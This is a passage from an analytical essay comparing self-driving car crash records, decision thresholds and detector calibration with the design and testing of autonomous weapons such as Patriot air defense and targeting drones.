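The current version, NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), took effect in June 2025. Companies must report a crash within five days if someone is killed or taken to a hospital, an airbag goes off, or a vehicle hits a pedestrian, cyclist or motorcyclist. For automated driving systems, the same deadline applies if a vehicle has to be towed. Companies report less serious crashes of automated cars monthly, but only if the damage probably exceeds $1,000, no other vehicle was involved, or the automated car hit something rather than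 being hit.

Earlier versions of the order covered almost any contact. NHTSA explains in *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026) that it meant the new limits to filter out many crashes in which another vehicle hit a stationary automated car. It also declined to require reports of near misses, because of the burden on companies. It is keeping the order in this form for now and plans to write it into its regulations.

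NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* warns that the order does not require companies to report how many cars they operate or how far the cars travel, so a large number of crashes may only reflect a large fleet. The data on cars with driver assistance are weaker still, because most of these cars belong to private owners and the manufacturer may never hear about a crash. The NTSB has criticized manufacturers for not knowing enough about crashes that fall under the order.

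Companies can ask NHTSA to keep their written account of a crash confidential. Even a complete account is rarely as detailed as the NTSB's timeline of the Tempe crash. According to *SAVeD* (2025), a paper presenting crash and near-miss videos from social media, written crash reports often leave out the specific perception failure.

### Four classes of crash

Cummings and her co-author Bauchwitz used NHTSA's data to sort self-driving car crashes in California in 2023 into four classes.

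| Class | Share | What the crashes have in common | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible false detection | 50% | Another vehicle hit the car from behind, supposedly after it braked for something that wasn't there | Braking for a shadow |
| Unexpected action by others | 33% | The car responded badly to what another road user did | The Cruise car that dragged a pedestrian |
| Missed detection | 10% | The car ran into something it had not detected | Poles, gates, flooded roads |
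| Planning mistake | 7% | The car sensed the scene correctly but chose a bad path | A path that led a cyclist to crash into the car |

Cummings treats false and missed detections as perception problems and the other two classes as planning problems, which attributes 60% of the crashes to perception. But the reports describe what happened on the road, so an outsider has to infer what the software did.

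That inference can go wrong even in cases that look simple. In March 2023 a Cruise car ran into the back of an articulated bus. Cummings writes in IEEE Spectrum's *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks* that the lidar had correctly detected the bus, though from the outside the crash looks like a missed detection. According to Cruise, a model had estimated the position of the bus's rear from the dimensions of an ordinary bus and rejected the lidar data that contradicted it. The failure was in tracking and in how the software chose between conflicting evidence, so a better sensor would not have helped.

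### Braking for nothing

By May 2022 NHTSA had received 758 complaints from owners of two Tesla models about phantom braking, in which a car brakes hard for an obstacle that isn't there. The complaints are good evidence that this happens, because a driver can usually see whether the road ahead is empty. They don't show how often it happens per mile, and they concern driver assistance, not robotaxis.

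For self-driving cars, Cummings relies mainly on crashes in which another vehicle hit the car from behind. She puts their share of crashes at 50%, compared with about 30% for human drivers. Land Line, a trucking magazine, similarly reports that nearly half of more than 200 crashes involving three companies over two years were of this kind. Cummings seems to count every rear-end strike as a "possible false detection", since she gives the same 50% figure for both. If so, the category would include a car hit while waiting at a red light.

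The comparison with human drivers is also misleading, because rear-end strikes can make up a larger share of crashes without becoming more frequent. Suppose human drivers have 100 crashes over some distance, and in 30 of them another vehicle hits theirs from behind. Self-driving cars that are hit from behind just as often, but have 70% fewer crashes of other kinds, would have 30 rear-end strikes and 21 other crashes over the same distance. Rear-end strikes would then be 59% of their crashes, compared with 30% for human drivers, even if the self-driving cars never braked for obstacles that weren't there.

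Better evidence comes from what the cars were doing when they were hit. *Characterization of ADS Performance by Pre-Crash Movement and Crash Type* (Wiacek, 2026) covers 1,493 crashes that NHTSA analysts coded, from July 2021 to June 2025. In 97% of rear-end crashes involving an automated vehicle, the other vehicle hit it from behind. Of the cars hit from behind with no safety driver aboard, 78% had stopped, 13% were moving at a lower constant speed and only 9% were slowing down. The reasons the analysts recorded for stopping or slowing include red lights, stop signs and traffic jams.

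Phantom braking could account for more or less than 9% of the strikes. A car that braked for a shadow, came to a halt and was hit a second later would count as stopped, while a car that was slowing down may have had a good reason. The NHTSA data also cover more cities and later years than Cummings's, so they cannot show how many of her cases involved phantom braking. But they show that a rear-end strike is poor evidence of a false detection unless the report gives some sign of sudden, unexplained braking.

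A car can also brake suddenly because it detects a real vehicle but mispredicts its path. In June 2022, a Cruise car turning left stopped in the middle of an intersection because it wrongly predicted that an oncoming Toyota Prius would turn. The Prius drove straight on and hit it, injuring people in both cars.

Cummings's 50% is therefore better read as the share of crashes in which phantom braking might have played a part. The 2025 change to the reporting order makes a better estimate harder to get. If a car brakes for a shadow and the driver behind taps its bumper, the company no longer has to report the crash unless the damage probably exceeds $1,000 or the crash meets one of the criteria for serious crashes.

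### Robotaxis and human drivers

The argument about rear-end strikes depends on the rate per mile. In her IEEE Spectrum article, Cummings wrote that self-driving cars seemed to have about twice the human rate of rear-end collisions. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, found no such excess at Waymo, the largest American robotaxi company. The study is an IIHS preprint that has not yet passed peer review.

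Robotaxi companies report scratches that human drivers wouldn't report to the police, so counting all reported crashes would make robotaxis look worse than they are. Teoh and colleagues read the accounts of 736 crashes and asked whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police. They answered yes or maybe for 22%. Among these, they compared the crashes involving driverless Waymo cars with police-reported crashes of human drivers in the same areas and years, excluding freeways.

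| Crashes per million miles, 2021–2024 | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| All crashes | 1.28 | 4.06 | 68% lower |
| Hit from behind (two vehicles) | 0.26 | 0.43 | 40% lower |
| Hit another vehicle from behind (two vehicles) | 0.04 | 0.43 | 91% lower |

The Waymo figure for being hit from behind is based on only 13 crashes. The 95% confidence interval for its ratio to the human rate runs from 0.35 to 1.03, so the true rate could be about the same as for human drivers but is unlikely to be twice as high. However, the figure excludes most rear-end crashes in the full sample because they were too minor, and these could include light taps after phantom braking. Waymo's cars might also brake for nonexistent obstacles but still be hit less often because they otherwise drive more gently.

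The overall difference is more secure. Waymo supplied the mileage figure, about 50 million miles, but it would have to be overstated roughly threefold to explain the whole gap. The result also agrees with earlier research, much of it by Waymo employees. Kusano and colleagues at Waymo published peer-reviewed comparisons in 2024 and 2025, and the 2024 one found a crash rate 55% below human drivers' rate. Company authorship is a reason for caution, but the IIHS researchers reached a similar conclusion after judging the severity of each crash themselves.

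Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix but only 35% lower in San Francisco, where much of the early testing took place. Nearly half of Waymo's crashes were on roads with speed limits of 25 mph or less, compared with 8% of human drivers' crashes. The researchers could not adjust the rates for this difference because nobody publishes mileage by speed limit.

Even 50 million miles is too little driving to compare fatal crash rates reliably. Human drivers in the study were involved in about 0.022 fatal crashes per million miles, so at that rate Waymo would have expected about 1.1. It had none, but a fleet exactly as dangerous as human drivers would have had none about a third of the time.

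Cummings argues that nobody can claim AI drives better than people, because remote staff help every company's cars. She is right that the crash rate measures the cars and the staff together. It is still a fair measure of whether the service crashes less often than human drivers do, but a poor one of how well the neural networks perceive the road.

### The Cruise crash

The Cruise crash of October 2, 2023, shows how several parts of an automated driving system can fail in turn, which a table of crash rates doesn't show. A pedestrian whom another car had knocked into the Cruise car's path spent almost a year in the hospital.

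The car made its first mistake before it hit the pedestrian. According to Cummings, its software had predicted a collision at least seven seconds in advance, but the car accelerated toward the predicted point and did not sound its horn. A cautious human driver who saw a pedestrian in front of another moving car would probably have slowed down. In the perception-to-action chain, prediction seems to have worked, but the decision rule did not make the car respond cautiously to the predicted danger.

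The car had no sensor underneath, but it still had two clues about where the woman was after the impact. Its camera had just detected her, and its accelerometers then registered a collision. Cruise reported that the software mistook the collision for a side impact, so the car pulled over out of traffic instead of staying where it was. The software therefore misclassified the collision, not the pedestrian.

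Pulling over after a minor collision is sensible because stopped robotaxis can block streets for hours and have held up emergency vehicles. The rule became dangerous because it depended on how the software classified the impact, and apparently did not require the software to account for a person who had been in front of the car a moment earlier. Engineers could write such a check by hand, without better image recognition. If the car has hit something and a nearby pedestrian has disappeared, it should not move until someone has looked.

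A drone could make a similar mistake if its tracking software treated a person who walked behind a truck as no longer there.

### Waymo and the school buses

In December 2025 Waymo recalled the software in its cars because they kept driving around stopped school buses. American law forbids this, since children may be crossing. Cummings reports that the recall covered all of Waymo's self-driving vehicles and that nobody had been injured. She gives the failure as an example of a planning mistake, in which the car senses the scene correctly and then does the wrong thing.

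That may be right, but the failure could also lie in classification. Driving around a stationary van is often correct. To treat a school bus differently, the software has to detect the bus and recognize the flashing lights or extended stop sign that show children may be getting on or off. If it missed those signals, its plan was reasonable given a wrong description of the scene, but if it recognized them and went ahead anyway, the decision rule was at fault.

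The weapons equivalent is a system that correctly identifies a person as a soldier but does not recognize that he is surrendering. The system misses a temporary signal that changes what it may do to him. Developers who report only how accurately their software labels people and vehicles would not detect this problem.

NHTSA's crash reports would not have revealed the school-bus failure either, because passing a stopped bus without hitting anything is not a crash. NHTSA says it also relies on complaints and news reports for problems like this. School officials in Austin, Texas, complained that Waymo's cars were still passing stopped buses after the company first updated its software. A software update can reach every car in a fleet quickly, but it may not fix the problem.

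The companies also had trouble fixing how their cars behaved around emergencies. Cummings's IEEE Spectrum article describes Cruise cars driving through active firefighting scenes and over fallen power lines, and similar trouble at Waymo. On July 8, 2026, NHTSA wrote to developers of driverless cars about a "clear pattern" of interference with police and other emergency workers. Mondaq's *Green Lights And Red Flags* (2026) reports that the cars had entered emergency scenes, blocked ambulances, and failed to respond to flares, smoke and traffic cones. The agency's head told companies to address the problem quickly, according to Claims Journal's *Companies Must Address Self-Driving Car Interference With Emergency Vehicles, NHTSA Says* (2026). A week later, Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) reported that the government was working on safety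 requirements for how such cars behave.

The NTSB is also investigating a crash in which a Waymo car hit a nine-year-old in a school zone, causing minor injuries. Teoh and colleagues mention this case in the same study that found Waymo's crash rate was far below human drivers'. A fleet can crash less often than human drivers and still fail in situations that most of them handle easily.

### What the fleet record can tell weapons developers

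This record is most useful for the kinds of failure it shows. A weapon could reject a correct sensor reading because it conflicts with a model's predictions, as Cruise's car did with the bus. It could lose track of a person who is briefly out of sight, or recognize an object but miss the signal that protects it. These failures aren't specific to driving, and developers can test weapons for each of them.

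The record also supports Cummings's advice to test weapons physically. Stopped school buses and fire scenes are common and foreseeable in city traffic, but the companies still put cars on the road that handled both badly. If testing misses problems this familiar, it will probably miss some of the stranger situations in a war.

Her claim that false detections came as a surprise is less convincing. She acknowledges that researchers have long known that self-driving cars can detect obstacles that don't exist, and Uber's action suppression was already a response to that problem. Developers may have underestimated how often false detections would occur in traffic, which is harder to learn from a simulator.

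Crash rates per mile do not carry over to weapons. A crash rate combines how often the car meets each kind of situation with how likely it is to fail when it does:

crashes per mile = sum over situations of (encounters per mile × chance of a crash at each encounter)

The same arithmetic applies to illegal passes of school buses. Suppose a car meets a stopped school bus once every 5,000 miles and wrongly passes one in ten, so it makes the mistake once every 50,000 miles. On a route where it meets one every 10 miles, the same software would make the mistake once every 100 miles. A drone searching for tanks doesn't meet school buses or red lights, and the enemy partly determines how often the drone meets a decoy or a civilian truck.

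Miles are also the wrong unit for most weapons. A missile battery may stand still for weeks, so its failures per mile would be meaningless. Other units can give very different failure rates for the same events. The Patriot's two shootdowns of friendly aircraft in 2003 amount to 18% of its engagements, or one in about 20,000 friendly flights.

Waymo's crash rate is not a reliable guide even to another robotaxi company's. Cruise published no comparable mileage, so Teoh and colleagues could not calculate its crash rate, but they judged 35% of its reported crashes serious enough to interest the police, compared with 18% of Waymo's. The difference may partly reflect where and when the two companies drove, which is also a reason not to apply one fleet's record to another.

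The chance of failure at each encounter is closer to what a weapons developer needs. Testers can measure it on a range by showing the weapon the same truck or surrendering soldier many times, in different light and from different angles. The result would still depend on how much evidence the developer requires before the weapon acts.

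## Setting the threshold for action in cars and air defense

How much evidence a system should require before it acts depends on how harmful each kind of mistake would be. A car has to brake before its software can confirm that something is in the way, and a missile crew may have to fire before it can confirm that a track is hostile. Lowering the decision threshold, the level of evidence at which the system acts, reduces missed hazards but increases false alarms, and raising it has the opposite effect.

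Decision theory gives a rule for where to set it. Let p be the probability that the hazard is real, C_false the cost of acting when there is no hazard, and C_miss the cost of failing to act when there is one. The expected costs are:

Not acting: p × C_miss

Acting: (1 − p) × C_false

Acting is better when its expected cost is lower, which rearranges to

p > C_false / (C_false + C_miss)

If failing to brake for a hazard is 99 times as bad as braking needlessly, the car should brake whenever the probability of a hazard exceeds 1%. In *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, Elkan (2001) derives a general version of this rule and points out that acting on the less likely possibility can be rational. For example, a bank may sensibly refuse a large card payment that is probably legitimate.

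Elkan also warns against measuring costs from different baselines. C_miss is how much worse it is to ignore a real hazard than to act on it, so it includes only the harm that acting would prevent. An interceptor that hits half the time prevents only half the harm, so a crew should want stronger evidence before firing it. Uber's car would not brake hard just to make an impact less severe. A pedestrian is much more likely to survive a slower impact, and Uber's rule left that benefit out of C_miss.

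The same rule can be written with a single number, λ, which is how many false alarms a user would accept to avoid one miss (Taylor, Picón and Dhakal, 2026, *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving*). The software should keep a detection when its probability is at least 1/(1 + λ). Someone who would accept 99 needless slowdowns to avoid one collision gets the same 1% threshold as before.

### When real targets are rare

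Suppose that 1 radar track in 1,000 is a missile, and that a detector catches 99% of missiles and wrongly flags 1% of everything else. These numbers don't describe any real system. Given 100,000 tracks, the detector would produce the following results:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missiles | 99 | 1 | 100 |
| Everything else | 999 | 98,901 | 99,900 |

Only 99 of the 1,098 flagged tracks, or about 9%, are missiles. The detector classifies 99% of all tracks correctly, but most of its alarms are false because harmless tracks far outnumber missiles.

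By the formula, a crew should fire at a flagged track if a miss does more than about ten times as much harm as a false alarm. Bertuccelli (2004), in *Patriot Missile Supervisory Control Study*, a presentation for an MIT course, estimated that failing to launch could lead to thousands of deaths and launching by mistake to fewer than ten. With 1,000 deaths for a miss and ten for a false alarm, the threshold is about 1%, so the crew should fire even though the track is probably not a missile.

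Those losses are plausible for a ballistic missile that might carry a chemical warhead toward a crowded base, but not for the Tornado case, in which the Patriot computer labeled the aircraft an anti-radiation missile heading for the battery itself. If such a missile would kill five soldiers and a mistaken launch would kill two airmen, the threshold is 2/7, or about 29%. It would be lower if losing the radar also exposed the troops that the battery was protecting. Still, firing in self-defense should generally require stronger evidence than firing to protect a city.

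Bertuccelli's estimate of the harm from a false alarm is also too low, because it counts only the people in the aircraft. It leaves out the harm done when a defense makes its own side's pilots afraid to fly near it. Trench Art's *In 2003, a U.S. Air Force F-16 and a U.S. Army Missile...*, which draws on Benjamin Lambeth's history of the war, describes pilots who had to maneuver hard and release decoys when Patriot radars locked on to them. One F-16 pilot fired at a Patriot radar and destroyed its dish. The Air Force called this an accident, but other pilots were glad to have one less radar targeting them.

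Real Patriot batteries were much more selective than the illustrative detector. If they had fired at 1% of the 41,000 coalition sorties that the Defense Science Board counted, they would have fired at about 410 friendly flights instead of two. But these figures cover only launches, so they do not show how often the computer mislabeled an aircraft and the crew held fire.

### Delayed braking and broad missile criteria

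Uber and the Patriot's designers guarded against opposite mistakes. Uber worried about needless braking, so it delayed the car's response, and in Tempe the car did not brake in time. The Patriot's criteria for anti-radiation missiles were broad enough that the system was unlikely to miss one, and over Kuwait the battery fired when it should not have.

Uber had some reason to worry about needless braking. According to the NTSB, its test cars had 37 crashes and other incidents in automated mode in the 18 months before the Tempe crash. In 25 of them, another vehicle hit the test car from behind, though the NTSB does not report how many of these followed needless braking. The test car hit something in only two incidents. In one it hit a bent post, and in the other it hit a parked car after the operator had taken over. Being hit from behind was therefore the main danger by number of crashes, but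 the formula also includes the severity of each outcome, and a pedestrian's death can outweigh many minor rear-end crashes.

According to Streetsblog LA, two anonymous sources told The Information that Uber had made its emergency braking less sensitive to unidentified objects. The NTSB does not mention such an adjustment in its report on the car's automation, but it describes a rule with a similar effect. The software did not treat an object labeled "other" as a possible obstacle unless it was directly in the car's path.

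Uber also relied on the operator to deal with emergencies, which made a miss by the software seem less serious. Suppose a collision is 1,000 times as bad as a needless emergency stop. If nobody is watching, the software should brake when the probability of a collision exceeds about 0.1%. If an operator prevents 99 of every 100 collisions that the software misses, a miss is on average only 10 times as bad as a needless stop, and the threshold rises to about 9%. A threshold set for an attentive operator is therefore far too high for one who is looking at her phone.

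Less is public about how the Patriot's designers weighed the two errors. FlightGlobal quotes a senior Royal Air Force source who said that Patriot's targeting was so generic that "many coalition aircraft could meet its engagement criteria". The crew's training did not make up for this. The Ministry of Defence reports that the training focused on recognizing generic threats, not on the threats specific to Iraq or on identifying false alarms.

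In both cases, the rules also set how long to wait for more evidence. Waiting helps if the evidence improves while there is still time to act. A delay would probably have led the Patriot computer to reclassify the Tornado, but Uber's software still predicted a collision when its one-second hold ended.

Both accidents involved more than thresholds. A lower braking threshold would not have helped Uber's car much unless the software had also treated the pedestrian's changing labels as a sign that its predicted path for her might be wrong. Bertuccelli likewise doubted that the theory fully described Patriot crews. The crews knew that the radar sometimes showed false targets, but they didn't seem to demand more evidence or lose trust in the system. He suggested that a better model would have to include time and pressure.

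Uber corrected its system by removing the one-second hold and allowing the car to brake harder and sooner, whereas Patriot's commanders made it harder to fire. According to Hawley, putting launchers on standby did not prevent the F/A-18 shootdown, and the Air Force then withdrew the batteries' authority to fire without its approval, even in self-defense. Trench Art reports instead that commanders barred crews from putting launchers in fully automatic modes. Hawley is probably the better source, but in both accounts commanders restricted automatic firing.

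Hawley thinks the Air Force's decision in effect "took Patriot out of the fight", because there is often too little time to get approval before a ballistic missile arrives. Bertuccelli gives a flight time of three to four minutes for Iraq's Al Samoud missile, and up to 100 seconds for detecting the launch, identifying the target and preparing an interceptor. Iraq fired no more ballistic missiles that Patriot had to stop, so nobody found out how much harm the restriction would have done. Uber's correction did not get a hard test either, because the company tried it only at low speed.

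Other changes make it easier to tell a hazard from a harmless object, so they can reduce both false alarms and misses, which changing the threshold cannot do. Uber's new software kept an object's tracking history when its label changed. The Defense Science Board recommended safe return corridors for friendly aircraft, and the head of the Royal Air Force's Strike Command wanted every aircraft to complete an IFF check with a controller after takeoff.

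### Safe defaults

A self-driving car that can't reliably identify what is ahead can usually slow down. Likewise, a weapon sent out to find targets can usually hold fire, but a missile battery under attack may have no equally safe option.

| | Car | Air-defense battery under attack | Offensive weapon looking for targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of a false alarm | A needless slowdown, sometimes a rear-end collision | A friendly or civilian aircraft shot down | Civilians or friendly troops killed |
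| Cost of a miss | A collision | A missile gets through | The target survives, at least for now |
| What to do when unsure | Slow down | Possibly nothing safe | Hold fire |

These defaults are not always safe. Hard braking is dangerous on a crowded highway, and the Cruise car should not have pulled over with a woman trapped underneath it. An air-defense crew that suspects an anti-radiation missile could in principle switch off its radar, but it would then be unable to detect the ballistic missiles it was there to intercept. Friendly soldiers may die if a drone holds fire while enemy tanks are shelling them.

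The differences between cars and weapons still affect where to set the threshold for action. The cautious choice for a car is usually to act on weak evidence, while for an offensive weapon it is to wait for strong evidence. If wrongly striking a civilian vehicle is 99 times as bad as letting a tank escape, the weapon should fire only when it is at least 99% sure the target is a tank. An air-defense battery's threshold could be almost anywhere between these, depending on what it is defending and what else is in the sky.

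Designers can also let a system refer doubtful cases to a person. *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention for Imbalanced High-Stakes Decision Support* (2026) criticizes traditional methods for forcing a decision on every case and proposes letting the software abstain. But abstaining is safe only if little can go wrong while the person decides. A drone circling a parked truck may be able to wait several minutes. Uber's hold gave its operator one second, and no alarm sounded until the end of it.

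### What a learned score adds

The problem of setting a threshold doesn't depend on machine learning, because every detector has one, whether engineers write it down as a speed limit or apply it to a neural network's output. As far as the choice of threshold goes, the Tempe crash and the Patriot shootdowns therefore show only that designers sometimes choose badly, and a developer of learned weapons can use both cases.

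In a written rule, the threshold applies to a measured quantity such as speed, while in a neural network it applies to a score between 0 and 1 that looks like a probability. If the score is not actually a probability, the threshold will not correspond to the level of certainty its designers intended.

*Generalization Under Scrutiny* (2026), a survey of object detection in unfamiliar conditions, calls a detector calibrated when its scores match how often it is right. For example, about 80% of the detections it scores at 0.8 should be correct. Engineers need calibrated scores to use the cost formula. According to *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025), a paper on medical classifiers, they can then work out how to move the threshold when the costs or the share of real cases changes.

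Networks usually calculate their scores with a method called softmax, which does not guarantee calibration. *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts* (2025) describes the method. A network first gives each label a raw number. Softmax raises the constant e (about 2.72) to the power of each number, then divides each result by their total so that the scores add up to 1. If the raw numbers for "tank", "truck" and "bus" are 2, 1 and 0, the scores are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. If the raw numbers are 4, 2 and 0, the scores are 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02. "Tank" comes first in both cases, so a test that checks only the top label would find no difference. But a weapon with a threshold of 0.8 would attack only in the second case.

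The same paper gives an example in which a network had to judge whether an image contained a vehicle. Its scores were too close to 0 and 1, and the researchers had to make them less extreme. This kind of overconfidence would push a car and an offensive weapon toward opposite errors:

- A car with a 1% threshold fails to brake if the true probability of a hazard is 2% but the network's score is 0.1%.
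- A weapon with a 99% threshold fires if the true probability of a legitimate target is 90% but the score is 99.5%.

A record of cars failing to brake could therefore point to a flaw that makes a weapon fire too readily. Investigators would need the scores to establish this, but the public record of the Tempe crash does not include them.

*Query2Uncertainty* (2026) describes overconfidence as a known problem in neural networks that detect objects for self-driving cars. Closer to air defense, *Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments* (2026) warns that learned radar detectors tend to become overconfident when the echoes differ from those in their training data. The US Air Force reportedly had a similar problem with an experimental targeting model.

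Scores can also be too low. *Correctness Metric Matters* (2026) examines software that finds people in infrared drone images, where a person covers an average of only 0.09% of the image. A common training method meant to improve calibration judges each detection by how well its box overlaps the box that a human drew. When the target is this small, a box can be visibly on the person and still fail this test, so the method trains the network to give low scores to correct detections. This fault could make a search-and-rescue drone miss survivors. It could also make an armed drone miss bystanders if the drone used the same score to avoid them.

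Poor calibration is not inevitable. Mahin, Das and colleagues (2026), in *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?*, trained five detectors on images of clear daytime driving and tested them in fog, rain, snow and darkness. Detection performance fell by as much as 63% at night. The confidence scores of the three detectors from the widely used YOLO family matched their accuracy better than those of the other two. But this kind of comparison covers only the objects that a detector reports, so it leaves out any pedestrian the detector misses.

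Engineers cannot assume that a detection threshold will keep the same balance of errors after dark. Taylor and colleagues set a threshold on clear-day images so that a YOLO detector would miss no more than 20% of objects. At night, the detector missed 28% to 36% at the same threshold. A separate threshold for night images brought the miss rate back to 20%, but the detector then produced 43 to 117 false alarms per image. Most of these might be far from the car's path, so the figures do not show how often a car would brake.

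Engineers can often compensate for inaccurate scores if they have examples from the conditions in which the detector will work. They compare the scores with how often the detector was right, then correct the scores or move the threshold. *Decision from Suboptimal Classifiers* (Perez-Lebel, Varoquaux and colleagues, 2025) proves that applying the cost-based threshold to corrected scores gives the best decisions possible from the scores alone. Moving the threshold works equally well as long as higher scores never mean a lower chance of being right.

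A score can be correct on average but dangerously wrong for one group of tracks. Suppose 100 tracks each receive a score of 0.9 and 90 of them are missiles, so the score is calibrated. The other ten might all be friendly jets with dead transponders, descending toward their base. The true probability that such a jet is a missile is zero, but no threshold can separate it from the missiles because they all have the same score. Perez-Lebel and colleagues recommend further training or separate corrections for such groups. Developers would have to know enough about the groups to look for them, and they could not learn this from an average calibration figure.

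The share of missiles in the training data matters too. Developers often add examples of a rare class so that the network learns to recognize it. If half the training tracks were missiles, the illustrative detector's alarms would be right 99% of the time on similar data, but only 9% of the time in a sky where 1 track in 1,000 is a missile. Elkan gives a formula for adjusting the probability to the new share of missiles. Expressed as odds, it multiplies the original 99 to 1 by 1/999, which gives about 1 to 10. The formula assumes that missiles and other aircraft look the same as in training, and that someone knows how common missiles are.

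In a war, both assumptions may fail. *Query2Uncertainty* reports that corrections fitted to familiar data stop working when conditions change, and *Generalization Under Scrutiny* adds that recalibrating a detector is difficult without labeled examples from the new conditions. Carmakers can collect millions of images and have people label them, but Patriot batteries engaged only nine ballistic missiles in the whole 2003 invasion. Even with correct labels, nine examples would have been far too few to check whether a score of 0.99 meant a 99% probability.

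## Unfamiliar scenes and deliberate deception: what experiments show

A drone that learned to recognize tanks from daylight photographs may miss a tank at dusk, or one that the enemy has painted to fool it. Dusk is an ordinary distribution shift, because conditions differ from the training data but nobody chose them to cause a mistake. The paint is deception, because an opponent looks for something the software gets wrong and arranges for the software to encounter it. Self-driving cars encounter unfamiliar scenes every day but rarely encounter anyone trying to fool them. Their record could therefore be a fair guide to how a weapon copes with changes like dusk, but a poor one for deception.

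Developers need separate tests for unfamiliar scenes and deliberate deception. *Benchmark II* (Afina and Mannsperger, 2026), a summary of a conference held by the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), describes three kinds of testing. Reliability testing checks whether a system performs as its makers claim. Robustness testing checks whether it still works on inputs unlike its training data, and security testing checks whether it resists deliberate attack. Each needs its own methods and experts, and a system that passes one may fail another.

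Some cases are hard to classify as either distribution shift or deception. *Exploring Synthetic Data for Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Systems* (Deng 2023), also published by UNIDIR, groups camouflage with harsh conditions such as dust, smoke and worn sensors, and lists jamming and unexpected tactics as actions by an adversary. But soldiers who hang a net over a tank want to hide it and can try a different net if the drone still finds it, so camouflage belongs with deception. A metal screen welded over the turret to stop drones is closer to distribution shift, because it changes the tank's outline only as a side effect.

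### Familiar objects in unusual poses

Alcorn, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Strike (with) a Pose*, tested how an image classifier handles familiar objects seen from unfamiliar angles. They bought about 100 3D models and kept the best 30, all of objects found in traffic, such as school buses, fire trucks and traffic lights. They used a graphics program to draw pictures of each object and had Inception-v3, a Google network that had learned 1,000 categories from 1.2 million photographs, label them. It correctly labeled 83% of the pictures drawn from typical viewpoints, compared with 77% of ordinary photographs, so the drawings themselves were not hard to recognize.

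The researchers then turned each object to random angles and moved it to random positions in the camera's view. For the median object, the network labeled only 3.09% of these pictures correctly. Turning a correctly labeled object by as little as 8 to 10 degrees could produce a wrong label. Changing the lighting made little difference.

The 3% comes from random poses, so it does not estimate how often a car would recognize a bus. Those poses include a bus standing on its front end and many positions far away, where the network did worst. The plain background also removed clues such as a road. If one bus in 1,000 on real streets were in a pose as odd as these, the network's accuracy on buses would fall from 83.23% to 83.15%, a change that an ordinary test would hardly detect. An opponent who could put every bus in an odd pose would reduce the accuracy to about 3%.

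The network's typical score for its chosen label was 0.41 when it was right and 0.21 when it was wrong. A weapon that held fire unless the score was high would mostly have done nothing, so many of the errors would have caused no harm. But the network also made mistakes with scores of at least 0.7, and counting only those, the median object still received 240 different wrong labels.

Nearly all the poses that fooled Inception-v3 also fooled two other classifiers trained on the same photographs. This may not show that the networks share a particular weakness, because if the other two also misclassified about 97% of random poses, they would have failed on nearly all of these anyway. About three-quarters of the poses also fooled YOLOv3, an object detector trained on a different collection of images. An enemy might therefore be able to develop a trick on one network and use it against another.

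Adding the odd poses to the training data helped little, because the retrained network still did poorly on other objects of the same kinds, such as a model of bus it had not seen. Cummings (2021), in *Rethinking the Maturity of Artificial Intelligence in Safety-Critical Settings*, calls this approach "finger-in-the-dyke engineering", because developers have to collect more examples for every new gap. She overstates the experiment's result when she treats it as proof that AI in transport cannot cope with unexpected poses, such as a motorcycle lying on the ground after an accident. Alcorn and colleagues tested general-purpose networks on single pictures, whereas a car receives a series of images of the motorcycle and can brake for it without labeling it correctly. A weapon depends more on the label, because the label determines whether it may attack.

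### Darkness, weather and small targets

The networks in that experiment are now old, so the 3% should not be applied to current ones. But newer detectors also lose accuracy in unfamiliar conditions, as Mahin and colleagues found with night scenes. They had trained the detectors only on clear daytime images, so their result shows what happens when a condition is missing from the training data. It does not show how well a commercial car detects objects at night, because its developer would normally include images taken after dark.

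Carmakers can prepare for night driving because they know it will happen, but an army may not know which country it will fight in. Simmons-Edler and colleagues point out that even varied training data may not be enough. In their example, developers train a weapon on images from many climates but test it only in temperate Europe. Each time they adjust the weapon to do better in those tests, they may make it worse in the tropics, and the European results would not reveal this.

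People can appear very small in aerial images, a problem that cars seldom have to the same degree. In the infrared drone images studied in *Correctness Metric Matters*, a person covers an average of 0.09% of the picture. In an image of 640 by 512 pixels, that is about 295 pixels, or a square 17 pixels wide. A network trained on such images can learn to find people in them, but it has very little information to distinguish a soldier from a farmer. Road crashes provide little evidence about this difficulty because the objects involved are only meters away just before impact.

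### Experiments with deliberate attacks

Most of the well-known physical attacks on learned perception involve road signs. Cummings describes an experiment in which four stickers on a stop sign made a vision program read it as a 45 mph speed limit sign. Popular Science's *Autonomous war machines could make costly mistakes on future battlefields* reports that researchers used tape to make the 3 on a 35 mph sign look more like an 8, and a Tesla accelerated to 85 mph. In another experiment, a program identified an apple as an iPod because a paper label stuck to it read "iPod".

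Researchers have also fooled lidar. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (Chen, Chu and colleagues, 2026) reviews a 2015 study that used inexpensive laser equipment to make a lidar detect nonexistent objects, and a 2019 study that deceived systems combining several sensors. The 2019 result weakens common safeguards like Tesla's rule at Delray Beach that the camera and radar must agree before the car brakes, because an opponent might be able to make both sensors detect the same false object.

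Some laboratory attacks would not work in a war. Cummings cites research in which changing a single pixel produced a wrong label. Editing individual pixels usually requires access to the image inside the computer, so this is a smaller concern for a drone than paint or a decoy, which work from outside. Many attacks also depend on knowing the network's internal numbers. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) assumes this knowledge when it describes the search for failing poses, which it places on the boundary between deception and unfamiliar inputs. A developer testing his own product has that knowledge, but an enemy would probably have to capture a weapon, steal its software or experiment on a similar network.

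*Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (Williams and Yampolskiy, 2021) describes an experiment in which researchers trained a software agent while an adversary chose the disturbances it faced. This revealed failures that random disturbances would almost never have produced. Even long tests of a weapon in noisy or varied conditions can therefore miss serious faults.

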